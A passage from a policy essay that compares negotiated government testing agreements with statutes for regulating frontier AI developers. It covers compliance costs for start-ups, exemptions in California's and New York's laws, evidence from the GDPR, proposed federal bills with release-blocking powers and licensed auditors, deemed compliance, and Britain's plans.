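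Other facts fit the argument less well. The limits lasted less than three weeks, and officials approved more than 100 organisations for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The restrictions also applied to two of the market leaders. A small developer with a weaker closed model could keep selling it while Anthropic's best models were off the market, so the government's interventions probably helped some newcomers during those weeks.

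The argument is stronger when applied to who writes the rules. Three leading developers reviewed a draft of the White House framework, and Meta's chief executive largely wrote the September accord. No trade association for start-ups seems to have had a comparable role in either.

The essay also predicts that big companies will prefer informal influence to a comprehensive law. Yet Anthropic has asked for regulation that covers all frontier developers, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen a law it once opposed, as Constantin reported. The essay answers that a mandatory system would only lock in the leaders' advantages. That may be true, but then no position the leaders take could count against the theory. A better test would be whether a mandatory system had public criteria that a newcomer could meet.

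A deal can also give its holder an advantage under a statute. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and the federal government. Suppose a testing contract barred a developer from publishing results that California required it to summarise. The developer could follow the contract, but a start-up without a federal contract would not have this exception. No developer appears to have used the clause yet, and the word "strictly" should keep it narrow.

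### What compliance costs

Statutes can hurt newcomers through fixed costs, such as the time it takes to write a safety framework.

The best official estimate of a frontier rule's burden comes from the Commerce Department. In 2024 it proposed that developers of the most advanced models file quarterly reports, which it estimated would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* puts this at about 333 hours per company. At $100 an hour, roughly what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, that is around $33,000 a year, or 0.08% of the start-up's revenue. For a company with $600 million in revenue, the share is one-fifteenth as large.

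Three industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. One chief executive, whose start-up handles cryptocurrency payments and doesn't build frontier models, put the annual cost at up to $815,500, or 2% of the start-up's revenue. Companies have a reason to give high figures, but government estimates are not reliable either. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that one estimate of paperwork costs was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

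European estimates vary more because they cover different duties. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) calculated that complying with the rules for general-purpose models would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules, and it studied a European Parliament draft that predated the code of practice written by experts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher costs, up to €400,000 or 17% of development costs, but for AI systems under the Act more broadly. Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance would cost about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. That estimate was for a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, so it is a poor guide to the costs for a frontier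 model.

This start-up's compliance costs may be better compared with its training budget than with its revenue. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model with 10^25 operations at tens of millions of euros. Costs have fallen since, but the start-up used 20 times as much computing and must have raised a lot of money from investors to pay for it. A company that can spend $100 million on training can probably find $1 million for compliance. Staff may be harder to find, since the few employees who can test a model for dangerous abilities are often also building the next one.

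None of these estimates measures what companies spent under California's law or the EU's code. Those figures would be more useful, and regulators could ask for them.

### Evidence from European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a uniform rule can affect small companies. It has been in force long enough for economists to study its effects.

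In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run people's use of apps, and the benefit they got from them, would be about a third lower than without the law. The findings on exits and new apps rely largely on comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 may explain part of the drop. The study did not try to measure the value of better privacy.

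In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring their audiences. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which increased a standard measure of market concentration by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

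The app study's findings probably don't apply well to frontier AI. The GDPR covers almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, and many apps are made by one or two people. A few thousand euros of legal advice can make such an app not worth selling. That cost would not stop anyone from developing a frontier model, and the state laws exempt small developers from their most expensive duties.

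The supplier study is more relevant. Websites were worried about their own legal position and dropped small suppliers because large ones seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework and a CAISI test, even though no law requires a start-up to have either. An exemption would not help the start-up win that customer, so the start-up might do better to follow the stricter rules voluntarily. Start-ups could face the same pressure without any statute if customers treated a place in the White House framework as a seal of approval.

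### Exemptions and the models they let through

California's lawmakers deliberately considered start-ups' interests when writing the law. According to an early California State Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Lawmakers raised it to $500 million in the final law.

*More on SB 53*, an essay by a critic of the law, accepts the practical case for lighter duties for small developers, because expensive compliance programmes could otherwise protect incumbents. But it points out that a model is no safer because a start-up trained it. The essay considers the whole law a mistake, so it doesn't argue for extending it to more companies, but its objection is still a serious problem for the law's supporters. Even if a start-up's model were as good at hacking as Mythos, California would let the company release it with no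 safety framework and no testing. A small company may also have weaker defences against theft of its model's weights, and only large developers have to explain how they protect theirs.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law. This may happen soon. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a developer in 2026 could spend less than $10 million to match a 2023 model whose training had cost several times as much. An article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' analyses, cites a forecast of about 30 models above California's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If many of them come from small companies, the exemption will cover a growing share of powerful models.

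Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was reportedly worth $32 billion in April 2025 and had no product to sell. By contrast, a supermarket chain with $600 million in sales would be a "large frontier developer" from the day it began training its first frontier model, because the law counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. *More on SB 53* notes that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Few of them will train such a model, but any that did would also be new entrants.

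A sudden increase in duties at $500 million may also affect how companies grow. The essay's example of a threshold that distorts firms' growth is a French rule, studied by economists, that takes effect at 50 employees. This is a smaller worry for frontier developers, because few companies would turn away customers to stay below $500 million when the penalty for the worst single violation is $1 million.

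California could fix some of this soon. Ziosi treats which companies to cover as a question that is still open. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027. Because the law requires the department to aim the heavier duties at "well-resourced" developers, it could suggest counting money raised or spent on training. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered, which they often can't do now because private companies don't have to publish their revenue or training compute.

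### Lighter duties and open doors

Lawmakers could instead keep the exemption from paperwork but end the one from testing. Every developer above the compute threshold would check its model for a short list of dangerous abilities and publish a summary, while only large developers would write a full framework and send reports every three months. Small developers could then face penalties too, at a lower level. This would cost the start-up more than California's law does now, but much less than the European code. Under the EU's AI Act, reporting commitments in codes of practice should reflect a company's size and capacity, but the underlying duties to assess and reduce risk stay the same.

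Templates would make those duties cheaper to meet. The EU's code includes a standard form for documenting a model, and California and New York let a developer put its transparency report inside the technical document that it would publish anyway. A start-up can also copy from the safety frameworks that its larger competitors have published, but not from a confidential testing agreement. It might copy a framework's text without doing the work the text describes, so a good template would require facts, such as which tests the company ran, who ran them and what they found.

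A start-up also needs somewhere to get its model tested. CAISI could publish an application form, the criteria it uses to choose models and the usual waiting time. It would still have to turn some developers away, particularly if 200 models qualify by 2030, but they would know why. The criteria could be simple, such as the model's scores on public hacking tests and its likely number of users. Publishing the criteria would not reveal the classified questions that CAISI asks later.

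Legal costs are a minor obstacle compared with the cost of computing power. SB 53 also set up a process to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly to serve people who can't afford their own. The plan is due by January 2027, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. A cluster big enough to train a frontier model would cost far more than a typical state research programme, so CalCompute is more likely to help universities and small companies study models than to produce a rival to OpenAI.

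Some newcomers adapt an open model instead of training one from scratch. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. The status of a company that heavily retrains the model is less clear. Both state laws count the computing for "the original training run" as well as later changes, and a reader of *More on SB 53* asked why that wouldn't include the original developer's share. If it did, a small company could become a frontier developer with a few weeks of fine-tuning. New York's office can write rules (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), so it could settle the question without waiting for the legislature.

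### Open and foreign developers

Deals work poorly with developers that don't need the government's goodwill. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not party to the September accord or to any of CAISI's announced agreements. The United States can restrict the chips they use, but it can't offer them much in return for early access to their models.

Officials can still test an open model without a deal, because anyone can download the weights. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025 and published the results. But the models were already public by then, and neither CAISI nor DeepSeek could have withdrawn the downloaded copies.

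Statutes formally apply to these developers. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention nationality, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people copy and modify it. California would therefore require a transparency report from a Chinese company that released a large enough open model to Californians. But the state would have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. The EU has more leverage over a developer that wants European business customers.

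American start-ups with closed models may fairly complain that they follow rules their foreign competitors can ignore. The complaint is stronger in Europe than in California, where small developers have few duties.

The White House framework may also influence how the start-up releases its model. If the start-up keeps the model closed and the NSA decides it is covered, the government will expect up to 30 days of access and a say in who gets the model first. If the start-up publishes the weights instead, the framework's exemption for open models lets it do so immediately. The start-up may have good reasons to prefer an open release, which lets researchers inspect the model and other small companies build on it. But the framework makes open release the quicker option even though it is the only kind that nobody can reverse.

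## Proposals to put negotiated access into law

American officials still need a developer's consent to test a closed model before its release. Several bills in Congress would require developers to give that access, let officials stop a release, or require inspections by licensed private auditors. None has become law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

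### Making the tests compulsory

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* in July. The bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A board of officials and outside experts would decide which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to be covered. The developer would also have to list the model in a public registry, though it could contest that requirement.

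Under the bill, a company that released a model without giving the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw it and grant access. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could not block the release, whatever it found, but would offer "voluntary security guidance", much as CAISI does now.

The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities and makes no exception for small companies or open models, so it would cover a start-up whose model was as good at hacking as Mythos. The strongest objection is that the NSA has its own uses for a hacking model. Any copy of the weights it held would also give spies another copy to steal. A developer might accept that risk more readily with a civilian evaluator.

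An older bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would give the job to the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It went to a Senate committee in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

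On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection doesn't show how many senators supported the bill, because they never voted on it.

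### The House bill and state law

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

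In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced part of it as a separate U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three levels of duty.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
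| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period | Continuing inspection by a licensed auditor |

The bill would fix several weaknesses in the California and New York laws. Officials would set minimum contents for safety frameworks, so a company could not comply with an empty one. Loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which should cover the attack on Hugging Face. Small developers could also face penalties. The heavier duties would depend on spending as well as revenue, so they would not apply to a supermarket chain that trains one model. But Safe Superintelligence would still avoid them while it had nothing to sell.

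But officials could only raise the thresholds. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The trade-off is that it would preempt some state laws. The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law than the June draft did, but its preemption has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits that description, although a state might argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force. General laws would still apply, so California could still bring a case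 like its suit against OpenAI.

Preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, there might be no state or federal law requiring one.

In September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), it asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The FRONTIER Act would give states a role in enforcement in return, letting their attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue for penalties themselves. However, a federal suit over the same violation would put the state's suit on hold.

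Another sponsor of the draft, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the House to add rules on containing models during tests, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

### A legal power to stop a model

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a June 2026 essay that the government should have statutory power to block a release, with safeguards against favouritism. By September, Senate negotiators were considering such a power in a draft that also included a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But bipartisan talks between Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI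 safety talks stall out in Senate*.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed version. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order. It must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
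2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to hand over the information behind the order and show that it is adequate.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the secretary must publish a final order, with written findings, which lasts 90 days.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. Each renewal needs new findings.

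Anthropic would have been somewhat better off in June under these rules. It would have known what it had to do to get Fable 5 back, and it could have applied to have the order lifted and received an answer within 14 days. But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and the whole 18-day episode would have fallen within the provisional stage. The secretary would also choose who ran the hearing.

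The bill would bar any official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause is meant to end improvised orders, but it applies only if the official gives that risk as the reason. A future secretary could use export controls again by citing the threat from foreign military intelligence, as Howard Lutnick did in June, and arguing that it was a different kind of risk.

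The strongest objection to any blocking power is that a political appointee would hold it. Requiring written reasons would make favouritism easier to expose but would not prevent it, since a secretary could carefully justify an order against one company and never investigate its rival. An independent agency would be better protected from White House pressure, though it would probably take longer to set up.

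Anthropic and OpenAI would both gain from a statute. Anthropic has had two models shut down on a few hours' notice, so it would benefit greatly from a right to reasons and a hearing. It already pays for extensive testing, and a law would make competitors pay for it too. OpenAI has been more wary of a government veto and asked in June for a "repeatable process" instead. Such a process, which OpenAI would help design, would make its launch dates more predictable as it prepares to sell shares. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but they are a reason to check which other developers could meet the criteria.

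### Licensed private auditors

A public body may never have enough staff to inspect every leading developer closely. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have the Commerce Department license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and would require each very large developer to hire one.

The auditor would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough, not only whether the company followed its own framework. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the auditor another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The company would publish a redacted version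 of each regular report.

This goes much further than the September accord, which promised auditors who answer only to the company and its board. It would also provide the sanctions that King and Lenox found missing from Responsible Care.

The main weakness is that each developer would still choose, and presumably pay, its own auditor. An auditor known to be strict might lose customers to a more lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry and letting officials revoke the licence of an auditor that approves unsafe models. But it also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful. Officials could reduce the pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors to developers.

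Auditors would also have to apply a vague standard. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about a model that might speed up medical research and help someone make a weapon. Each auditor would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, so companies might face different tests.

### When a deal counts as obeying the law

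Deemed compliance means a government treats a company as having met one set of duties because the company has accepted another. OpenAI proposed this in an August 2025 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. Under the proposal, California would treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI.

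There is a good argument for letting an agreement with CAISI satisfy California's rules. Two governments gain little by making a company run the same test twice, and CAISI's evaluators know more about hacking and weapons than California's emergency office does. OpenAI would also have benefited, however, because it already had such an agreement and could have met the state's rules without doing anything new.

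Suppose California required every large developer to publish its safety framework, and one company's federal agreement required only that it let CAISI test its models. With deemed compliance, that company could keep its framework secret, while a competitor without an agreement would still have to publish. If CAISI later agreed to shorter tests, the company's duties under California law would also shrink, and the legislature and the public might not know. CAISI renegotiated its first two agreements in 2026 without publishing the changes. Federal officials could also decide which companies were exempt by choosing which ones to sign agreements with.

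The EU's code is a better candidate because its text is public and any provider can sign it. But it requires signers to publish less than California does, so the public would still lose some information.

California's and New York's laws let developers follow a designated federal standard, but only for incident reports, and a private agreement doesn't qualify. This option is much narrower than OpenAI's proposal. SB 53's exception for federal contracts that "strictly" conflict with it carries a risk closer to that of OpenAI's proposal, because a contract that few people have read can override a public duty.

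### Britain looks abroad first

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has chosen to seek international principles first. In a speech on 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office), he proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

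Most frontier developers are based outside Britain and could delay launching there to avoid a demanding British law, whereas shared principles might cover several large markets at once. But agreeing on those principles could take years, and they would not by themselves give the institute a right to see any model, so it would still have to ask developers for access. Britain could pass a short law on access without waiting for the G20.

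### Making a deal more like a rule

Governments will probably keep making some deals whatever Congress passes, because legislators can't anticipate every new AI ability. For everyday deals, Davidoff Solomon and Zaring recommend publishing the contract and treating similar firms alike. Governments could do the same with testing agreements and lose little speed.

CAISI could publish a standard agreement setting out how early a developer gives access, what it supplies, how long the tests last, and what both sides disclose afterwards. Classified questions and details of the developer's systems would go in a private annex. Any developer with a comparable model could sign on the same terms. If CAISI gave one developer a shorter review, it would publish the reason and offer the shorter review to others in the same position. The two bills contain some of these features, but mostly apply them to duties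 and orders rather than agreements.

| Feature | FRONTIER Act | Warner's July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard agreement | No, though its duties are public | No, though its access duty is public and the same for all |
| Equal terms on request | Auditors can apply for a licence under published rules | Operators of critical infrastructure would have a process for testing models before release |
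| Written reasons | Yes, for emergency orders | Not required for the NSA's conclusions |
| Deadlines for officials | Yes, for hearings and for requests to lift an order | None for finishing a test |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a court once the order is final | Developers can contest registration |
| Expiry date | 45 days for provisional orders and 90 for final ones | None |

Warner's process for critical infrastructure could replace one of the most troubling parts of the White House framework, the selection of trusted partners by officials and the developer. A hospital or power company could instead apply to test a new model against its own systems.

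The main drawback of a standard agreement is that it would be less flexible. A developer with an unusual model might need unusual terms, and officials might hesitate to grant them if every other developer could then ask for the same. Officials could limit that problem by defining which models are comparable. It would also help if each agreement expired after two years. CAISI would then have to revise the standard terms regularly, and a hasty concession would not last indefinitely, the way the government's terms for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac nearly did.
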